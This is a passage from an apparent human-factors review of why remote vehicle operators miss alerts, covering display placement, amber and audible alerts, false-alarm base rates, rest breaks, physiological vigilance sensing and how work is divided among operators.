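Half of the participants preferred the newer headset, and seven felt that it helped them concentrate, but their workload was about 12% lower on the physical screen. Feeling more focused evidently didn't measurably improve detection, at least over 15 minutes. Three participants couldn't imagine wearing a headset for a long period, as a monitoring shift would require.

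### Moving the display to the centre

In the early flight simulations, the automated engine gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the joystick task, so people might have missed failures only because the gauges were in an awkward place. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre and had 12 people without pilot training do the same three jobs.

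Detection was again poor in the six people whose automation had constant reliability, but not in the six whose automation had variable reliability, who showed no sign of neglecting their other tasks. Moving the gauges to the centre clearly didn't solve the problem, but the experiment can't show whether it helped a little, because everyone had the gauges there.

The better results with variable reliability suggest that the gauges were easy enough to see, and that people who missed failures probably checked them too rarely or too casually. Moving a display to the centre reduces how far the eyes have to move, but someone concentrating on a drifting circle can still fail to check the gauges, or glance at them without noticing that a pointer has shifted. Detection rates alone can't distinguish between the two. Eye tracking could help, because a miss after a long gap between glances suggests that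 the person wasn't looking, while a miss during a glance suggests that they looked but didn't notice.

Kalamkar and colleagues also found no large difference in miss rates between alerts in the centre of view and at the edge. Position may matter less than designers often assume, if people can easily see the whole display.

### An alert that told people to wait

In the Coventry study *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had people monitor three to nine simulated vehicles. Each vehicle's video had a coloured border, a short text message explaining any stop, and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds, which the researchers expected to draw attention to vehicles that might be stuck. To test this alert, they left it out of one stop in each 15-minute run and checked whether people missed more problems.

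Participants intervened less often with the amber border alert than without it, both when a vehicle needed help (p = 0.004) and when it was only waiting, for example while a passenger got in (p = 0.002). The alert therefore reduced unnecessary interventions, but it probably also led people to ignore some vehicles that needed help.

The meaning of the colours could explain this. Participants had learned that amber meant the vehicle had stopped but was expected to move again soon, which is a good reason to wait. Green meant that it was moving, so if the border stayed green while the timer counted up, participants could reasonably conclude that the software hadn't detected the stop.

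Bogg and Birrell put more weight on a general urge to act, because people find an unresolved situation uncomfortable and would rather do something than wait. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (r = 0.83), which supports this explanation. Both explanations may be right.

The evidence is fairly thin because each participant met only two genuine problems and two harmless stops without the alert. An individual's intervention rate for either could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The stop without an alert was also always that vehicle's last in the run, so something else about the end of a run could have influenced people.

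The text messages had a stronger effect than the border. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle requested help and did not intervene 94% of the time when it made no request. An operator who follows the messages this closely is unlikely to step in when the vehicle fails to detect a problem.

Stops for passengers accounted for 54% of unnecessary interventions. Participants said they couldn't tell whether people were still getting in or out, and some suggested a camera inside the vehicle or more frequent messages. But more messages may not help, because Coventry University reports that operators found too many of them distracting.

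Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a message confirming that it is working as expected, and send nothing when it is unsure. A vehicle with a broken connection then couldn't send false reassurance. But the operator would have to notice that a message was missing, and a missing message can't attract the attention of someone who is looking elsewhere.

### Alerts people can hear or feel

Audible alerts could reduce misses because operators can hear them while looking at the road. Looking at the road was probably the main cause of the extra misses when people drove and monitored together. Multiple resource theory also predicts that listening interferes relatively little with a visual task.

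In *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, Cummins, Lindstead and colleagues (2025) had 20 students listen for two brief sounds in recorded truck noise. A harmonious sound meant "friendly" and a dissonant one meant "enemy". In one session, the students also watched a stream of letters and pressed a key when a letter matched the one two places earlier. Their sensitivity (d′) to the sounds was not significantly lower with this added task.

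However, participants did worse on the letter task than when they did it alone. Similarly, an operator who hears every alert might drive worse as a result, which a record of missed alerts wouldn't show.

Medical alarms can also work better when they sound like what they stand for, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem. Cummins and colleagues describe earlier research in which people identified these alarms faster and more accurately than standard ones. When people had several tasks to do, they also responded more reliably with these alarms and missed fewer critical communications.

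People still miss some alerts that they can hear or feel. In *Auditory–tactile presentation accelerates target detection in a multitasking situation* (Gaillet, Suied and colleagues, 2025), 21 people pressed a trigger when they heard a burst of noise, felt a vibration from a belt around the waist, or received both at once. They missed 0.1% of these signals when they had nothing else to do. When they also had to track a target, watch gauges, manage fuel and answer radio calls, they missed 11.35%, even though the researchers had asked them to give priority to the signals and the tracking. Any response that took more than two seconds counted as a miss, so people may have noticed some of the missed signals late.

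The next table shows average reaction times.

| Signal | No other task | With flight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.26 s | 0.60 s |
| Vibration | 0.32 s | 0.63 s |
| Both together | 0.26 s | 0.55 s |

During the flight tasks, people responded faster to a combined sound and vibration than to either alone. They responded about a twentieth of a second faster than to sound alone. They also missed fewer combined signals than vibrations, but not significantly fewer than sounds.

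The researchers kept the vibration weak so that nobody could hear it, and a stronger one might work better. Vibration could also serve as a backup in a noisy control room. Combining sound and vibration may help only because it gives people two chances to notice the same event. If the time each signal takes to register varies, a person who responds to whichever registers first will be faster on average. The reaction times fitted this explanation, with no sign that the brain gained anything more from combining the two.

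*Effects of Temporal Characteristics on Pilots Perceiving Audiovisual Warning Signals* also found an advantage for warnings that used sound and vision at the same time when pilots were under a heavy load. Under a light load, sound alone also did well. The comparison used a score that combined speed and accuracy, so it doesn't establish that the pilots missed fewer warnings.

### Watching and listening for different problems

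When a warning light and an alarm signal the same problem, an operator can respond to either. But an operator who has to watch for a frozen picture and listen for an odd engine noise must attend to both, because these are different problems and each can be detected through only one sense.

In *Vigilance Performance Declines Faster When Monitoring for a Signal in Two Modalities* (2021), Peltier, Daley and colleagues first made the sounds and images about equally difficult. People were less accurate when they had to monitor both, and their detection of sounds declined more over time than when they monitored only sounds.

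A larger follow-up, *Focusing and Switching Attention During a Mixed Modality Auditory-Visual Vigilance Task* (Peltier, Guillory and colleagues, 2022), reproduced only part of this. It analysed data from 333 online participants. Everyone received the same mixture of written letters and spoken sounds, one every two seconds for about 33 minutes. Some had to respond to targets in one sense and ignore the other, while the rest had to respond to targets in both.

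People who watched for letters and listened for sounds detected 59% of the target sounds, compared with 79% for people who only listened for sounds. They detected 57% of the target letters, compared with 69% for people who only watched for letters. Detection didn't fall significantly over time in either comparison, and the trend wasn't significantly steeper for people who monitored both.

The people who monitored only one sense also responded to 44% of the harmless events in that sense. With so many false alarms, hit rates alone don't measure how well people distinguished targets from other events. Participants did the task at home with their own speakers, and practice during the task may have hidden a decline. Still, detection was lower throughout in both experiments, and it declined more steeply in only one.

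For a control station, this favours adding a sound to an alert that the operator already has to notice, rather than adding a separate stream of sounds to monitor.

### Alerts that stay until somebody responds

If an alert stays until the operator acknowledges it, a long look at the road causes a delay instead of a miss, as in the glance model. A lasting alert should also help someone whose attention has drifted, because it is still there when their attention returns.

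The delay can still be dangerous, so an urgent alert also needs a sound. An operator who is busy steering may acknowledge an alert to stop the noise and then forget why it sounded. A safer design would silence the alarm but keep the problem on the screen until somebody resolved it, with a reminder after a set time. The company would then have to record both when the operator acknowledged each alert and when they resolved the problem, because counting only acknowledgements would understate its miss rate.

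Persistent alerts can also pile up. Suppose alerts for a low battery, a jammed door and a vehicle stopped on a level crossing are all waiting, having arrived in that order, and each takes two minutes to handle. If the operator handles them in order of arrival, the vehicle on the crossing waits four minutes. If the software ranks alerts by urgency, that vehicle gets help immediately and the other two alerts each wait two minutes longer.

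The accuracy of the ranking depends on how well the software identifies each problem. A vehicle that fails to recognise the crossing might report an ordinary stop, and an operator working down the list would reach it last. The operator also has to look at the list, which participants in Colley and colleagues' experiment rarely did.

### Why a sensitive alarm can be mostly false

Software could catch more problems by raising an alarm on weaker evidence, but it would also raise more false alarms. When the problem is rare, nearly all of the alarms can be false even if the software is very accurate.

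Suppose software checks each vehicle once a minute for a dangerous fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving. It detects 99% of these faults and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of harmless checks. These numbers are invented. In 1,000 hours there are 60,000 checks, and one of them involves a real fault:

true alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 59,999 × 0.001 ≈ 60

share of alarms that are real = 0.99 / (0.99 + 60) ≈ 1.6%

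About one alarm in 62 is real because the fault has a low base rate, meaning it rarely occurs. If the same software checked for a fault that occurred once an hour, it would raise 990 true alarms and 59 false ones in 1,000 hours, so 94% would be real.

Software that required more evidence before alerting the driver would raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults. The table shows this trade-off for the rare fault over 100,000 hours of driving, in which 100 faults occur. It uses the bell curves of signal detection theory and varies only the evidence required, with the software's sensitivity fixed at d′ = 5.4.

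| False-alarm rate per check | Faults detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 96 | 600 | 14% |
| 0.001% | 88 | 60 | 59% |
| 0.0001% | 75 | 6 | 93% |

Whether the top row is safest depends on whether operators keep responding to its alarms. If they act on 99% of alarms in the third row, they and the software together catch about 87 faults. To catch as many with the top row, they would have to act on about 88% of its alarms, more than 98% of which are false. An operator who has checked dozens of alarms and found nothing could easily fall below that rate.

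False alarms may still be worth tolerating if they are quick to check. At the rate in the top row, an operator responsible for ten vehicles would get one about every 100 minutes. If each took ten seconds to dismiss, the lost time would matter very little compared with a serious crash. False alarms would do much more harm if each one made a remote driver look away from the road or stopped a vehicle in traffic.

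Software can also grade its alerts, with amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one. This lets it report weak evidence without requiring an immediate response. But the Coventry results suggest a risk that people will take amber as permission to wait.

Other checks are still necessary even with fewer false alarms. In the third row, 12 of the 100 faults trigger no alarm. An operator who has learned to trust the alarm may not look for these faults, much as people in the flight simulation missed failures of automation that usually worked.

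### Which changes have reduced misses?

| Change | Effect on misses | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Single monitoring screen (Kalamkar and colleagues) | No significant change | Reactions about 10% faster; most people preferred it |
| Newer headset instead of a screen (Kalamkar and colleagues) | No significant change | Half preferred it; workload was higher |
| Gauges in the centre (Singh and colleagues) | Detection still poor with constant reliability | None clear |
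| Amber border after 10 seconds (Bogg and Birrell) | Probably more genuine problems ignored | Fewer unnecessary interventions |
| Sound added to a vibration (Gaillet and colleagues) | Fewer misses | Faster reactions |
| Vibration added to a sound (Gaillet and colleagues) | No significant change | Faster reactions |

Adding a sound to a weak vibration reduced misses most clearly, and people did about as well with the sound alone. The medical alarms that resembled what they signalled also reduced missed communications. Both results support using alerts that people can notice and understand without searching a screen, but neither comes from a vehicle control station.

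Many studies of operators' displays measure outcomes other than missed alerts. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml tested three ways of helping a stopped vehicle with 18 participants. Telling the vehicle what kind of obstacle it faced felt like less work than drawing a path or placing waypoints, but it wasn't significantly faster. The participants handled one request at a time and had no other vehicles to monitor. An easier method might leave an operator more attention for other vehicles, but a company would have to count missed alerts from those vehicles to find out.

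## Do breaks, changes of task and separate roles restore detection?

Better displays have rarely reduced misses in experiments, so a company may prevent more of them by changing how long operators watch and what they do between sessions. In laboratory studies, short breaks and temporary changes of task have restored at least some of the detection people had lost. There is much less evidence on whether dividing the work between several operators helps.

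### Ten minutes of manual control

In 1996 Parasuraman and colleagues tested a remedy in the flight simulation where people tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions. In the "model-based" group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In the "performance-based" group, people took them over only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard by then. Control groups kept the automation on throughout.

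All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures when the automation came back on after the ten minutes of manual control. The experiment ended after about 40 more minutes of automated monitoring, so it is unknown how much longer the benefit would have lasted.

The performance-based method spares good monitors the extra work, but it depends on knowing what each person has missed. The researchers knew this because they had planned the failures, but a company would have to insert test alerts, and a few of these give only a rough score. An operator who normally detects 80% of alerts still has about a 12% chance of catching six or fewer out of ten. People who score badly also tend to do better next time by chance alone, so the improvement in the model-based group is more convincing.

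Parasuraman, Mouloua and Brian Hilburn described a follow-up with 24 pilots in the conference collection *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999). Tracking was hard for 20 minutes, easy for 20 and hard again for 20, to imitate take-off, cruise and landing. One group of eight pilots had help with tracking in the hard phases and took over the engine display for ten minutes in the easy phase. A second group had help when tracking was easy and extra manual work when it was hard, and a third group had neither.

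The pilots with well-timed changes detected significantly more automation failures than the others and rated their workload lower. They still detected more in the last 20 minutes, when the automation was monitoring the engines again. Pilots with badly timed changes did no better than those with none.

However, the successful group also had help with tracking during those last 20 minutes, which could explain some or all of their advantage. The 1996 experiment, by contrast, changed only who watched the gauges.

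Neither experiment included a group that rested for ten minutes, so the manual work may have helped mainly as an interruption. It may also have reminded people what a fault looks like. While they watched the gauges themselves, they had to catch every fault, not just the few the automation missed, which could have made them readier to report one later.

A control room could try something similar without making anyone drive. During a quiet period, the software could stop labelling stationary vehicles as "waiting" or "stuck", so the operator would have to judge each one. It could keep checking them in the background and raise an alarm if the operator overlooked a vehicle that needed help.

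### A rest or a different task

A rest of less than two minutes can restore sensitivity that people have lost during a short, intense task. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had students watch an oval that flashed every 1.2 seconds and press a key when it appeared 25 mm from the centre of the screen instead of 20 mm. In the larger of two experiments, 521 students did this for about three and a half minutes, spent 1 minute 46 seconds on one of five activities, and then watched the oval for about another three and a half minutes.

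The table compares performance just before and just after the interruption. Sensitivity is measured as A′, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Activity during the interruption | Change in sensitivity | Change in reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, with a countdown | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 (not significant) | 4 ms slower (not significant) |
| Watching for a particular letter | +0.004 (not significant) | 25 ms slower |
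| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 (not significant) | 18 ms slower |
| Watching the oval without a break | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Rest restored sensitivity completely but speed only partly. Average sensitivity across all groups had fallen from 0.900 to 0.865 before the interruption, and the rested group then reached 0.913. Reaction times had risen by about 50 milliseconds, and rest reversed only about a quarter of that increase. The remaining delay would hardly matter to a remote operator who has several seconds to respond.

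In the other experiment, with 266 students and shorter periods of watching, rest again improved sensitivity. Switching to the letter-watching task did not help sensitivity, which fell by 0.024, almost exactly as much as in the group that carried on without a break. People did slow down less after the switch, by 33 milliseconds compared with 70.

These experiments lasted only a few minutes and measured performance for less than two minutes after the interruption. They can't show whether such a short rest would help someone who has been watching for an hour, or how soon that person would need another rest. Mackworth's observers also recovered fully, but they had half an hour of rest after half an hour of watching.

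Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, interrupted a visual watch with either a rest or a different, demanding visual task. Responses slowed less with either interruption than during uninterrupted watching, but detection accuracy was the same in all three groups. In a second experiment, people rated the intervening task as more demanding than the watch but reported more boredom and mind-wandering during the watch.

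Ralph and colleagues conclude that breaking the monotony can help even when the new task is harder, which favours the underload account. Helton and Russell favour resource depletion, but their results are fairly similar. People who stopped watching to remember the positions of dots, which is also a demanding visual task, slowed down less than those who never stopped watching.

Helton and Russell base their case on the order of the five activities. They predicted that rest would help most and remembering letters next, because it shares least with the watch. The other two tasks would follow in either order, with uninterrupted watching last. Only two of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction, so chance alone would produce a match 1.7% of the time. The results for both sensitivity and reaction time matched. But rest coming first and uninterrupted watching last was hardly surprising. With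 those two places fixed, two of the six remaining orders fit, so chance alone would produce a match one time in three.

A turn at driving is therefore likely to refresh a remote operator's attention less than a proper rest, because driving and monitoring both depend on watching where things are. Driving or answering a spoken question like those in Mishler and Chen's study might still be better than another half hour of monitoring.

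Helton and Russell point out that breaks of unknown length don't always help, because waiting for the work to resume becomes another vigilance task. For the same reason, an operator who has to listen for calls during a break may recover very little.

*Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026) reviewed 52 studies and identified 18 ways to maintain vigilance. The most sustainable at work, meaning those people can keep using, were sleep and breaks, things people eat or drink, meditation or mindfulness, and changes to the task. These aren't necessarily the most effective. Caffeine, for example, improves overall performance and reduces the decline, according to Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), a review written with sentry duty in mind, but it can't replace a night's sleep.

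### Detecting failing attention from the body

A company could use sensors to estimate when an operator needs a break, instead of scheduling breaks in advance. *Psychophysiological models of hypovigilance detection* (Marois, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) notes that operators usually have to judge and report their own condition, and reviews the alternatives. Sensors could also warn of a problem before the operator misses anything, whereas test alerts reveal it only after a miss.

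Developers record signals such as eyelid closure, heart rate, breathing or the brain's electrical activity while people do a reaction test or rate their sleepiness. They then fit a statistical model that estimates the test result or rating from the signals. The model runs continuously while people work, and when its estimate crosses a threshold, the system can sound a prompt, change the division of work or call for a replacement.

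These signals partly reflect alertness because the brain system that regulates it also affects the heart and other organs. Heart rate and breathing change as people fall asleep, and drowsy people close their eyes more. But a model trained to detect sleepiness may not flag a wide-awake operator who is looking at the wrong screen. A remote driver concentrating hard on the road could miss half of the other vehicles' alerts without showing signs of drowsiness.

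Marois and colleagues found 21 studies that compared such a model with an accepted measure. Most were about driving, and the accepted measures varied widely, including sleepiness ratings, reaction tests and eyelid closure, which is a signal that other models use. If a heart-rate model agrees with eyelid closure, this shows that two bodily signals change together, but not that either predicts missed alerts. The studies also had problems with how they selected participants and analysed data, and few such models were in use at work. The models' accuracy scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a system would be right in a control room.

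More recent work has not filled this gap. In Prendez's healthcare research, the best predictions combined bodily signals, such as heart rate, skin temperature and eye movements, with information about sleep and surroundings. In a driving simulator, the main bodily predictor was how drivers looked at a virtual meeting they were attending while the car drove itself. This measures distraction more than fading alertness. It may also be more practical, because a camera can record where a person is looking, with no need to infer their state of mind.

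Prendez also found that drivers took over faster after an urgent warning than after a milder one. This is useful for designing alerts, but both warnings alerted drivers that they would have to act. A prompt meant to restore vigilance has to help people notice problems that trigger no alarm.

A system can also respond by changing the work. In an experiment with 36 participants, Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, used brain activity to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. Performance was better and workload lower with this system, but because the task was tracking, the result is only weak evidence about whether people would notice more alerts. In Sebastiani and colleagues' air traffic simulation, controllers' measured vigilance fell even though the system gave them more manual work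 whenever their vigilance was low.

Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies published from 2000 to 2025 and found that automation which adjusts to the person or situation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. That average covers different kinds of adjustment, made for different reasons, so it doesn't show that adjustments triggered by sensors work better than scheduled ones. The ten minutes of manual control in the 1996 experiment worked without sensors. To justify the cost and intrusion of monitoring its operators' bodies, a company would need to compare sensor-triggered breaks with the same number of scheduled ones.

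Many of the prompts would also be false. Suppose an operator's attention has lapsed in 5% of minutes, and a sensor correctly classifies 90% of attentive minutes and 90% of lapsed ones. About two-thirds of its prompts would then go to someone who was paying attention. A brief interruption might even help that person, but sending them on a break each time would leave the control room short of staff.

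### One operator, two operators or a rota

Kalamkar and colleagues advise against combining monitoring and driving. A company that follows this advice still has to decide who drives and when people change jobs, and each arrangement prevents one kind of failure but introduces another.

| Arrangement | Failure it prevents | Failure it introduces | Tested for remote operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person monitors and drives | A driver starts without having seen what led to the problem | The operator misses other vehicles' alerts while driving | Yes, in simulations |
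| The monitor hands the vehicle to a separate driver | The monitor looks away from the other vehicles to steer | The driver takes over without knowing the situation, or is busy with another vehicle | Only in parts |
| Operators change jobs on a schedule | Someone watches for too long without a break | A problem gets lost when people change places | Apparently not |

A person who both monitors and drives may already have seen why a vehicle stopped and what it was trying to do. A separate driver starts without this knowledge. In the Newcastle truck experiment, drivers who had been reading took over five seconds longer to react than those who had been watching, which gives some idea of the delay. A driver who rushes to make up the time may also miss something the monitor saw earlier, such as a pedestrian who has since walked behind the vehicle.

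Handing over a vehicle can also leave nobody in charge if the monitor stops watching it before the driver takes control. It would be safer to keep the vehicle stationary until the driver confirms that they have control. Meanwhile, the monitor could explain why the vehicle stopped and what is around it.

Researchers have tested the two roles separately. In the Coventry study of three to nine vehicles, participants decided which vehicles to pass to another operator, but the study didn't examine how well that operator would have driven them. The Newcastle drivers responded to requests from the truck, not from a colleague who had been watching it. Neither experiment shows how much information is lost when one person hands a vehicle to another.

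Separating the jobs may also make vehicles wait longer. The figures below assume two operators and 20 vehicles, each of which needs someone to drive it for an average of two minutes an hour. They use the same queueing formula and miss rates as the earlier estimates for a single operator.

| Division of work | Expected miss rate | Mean wait for a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator monitors and drives ten vehicles | 34% | 1 min |
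| One monitors all 20, the other drives | 25% | 4 min |

The lower miss rate is probably an underestimate, because it comes from people who watched only four vehicles. If watching 20 vehicles instead of ten raises the miss rate from 25% to more than 34%, separating the jobs worsens both detection and waiting times.

The separate driver would be free for a third of the time and could spend it watching the screens as well. Pairs of observers detect more targets than single observers, according to See. If each missed 25% of alerts independently, both would miss only about 6%, and the average miss rate over the whole shift would fall to about 19%. But they would probably miss many of the same alerts, because both could mistake a frozen picture for a jerky one. Each might also leave the watching to the other. Still, a driver who has been following the screens would know more about a vehicle before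 taking it over.

Scheduled rotation limits how long each person monitors at a stretch, but the turns may have to be short. If at least half of the usual decline in detection happens within 15 minutes, rotating every half hour would be too late to prevent most of it. Rotating every 15 minutes means four handovers an hour. If each takes both people two minutes, they spend eight minutes of every hour on handovers and may watch the vehicles less closely during that time. Keeping alerts on the screen until somebody resolves them would make it harder to lose track of a problem during a handover.

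Operators who switch from monitoring to driving change tasks but do not rest, and giving them a break requires a third person to cover the work. Alternating the jobs could also improve their monitoring, because people in Kessel and Wickens's experiment became better at monitoring a system after they had controlled it. Those participants practised for three days, however, so a few minutes of driving may add little for an operator who already knows how the vehicles handle.
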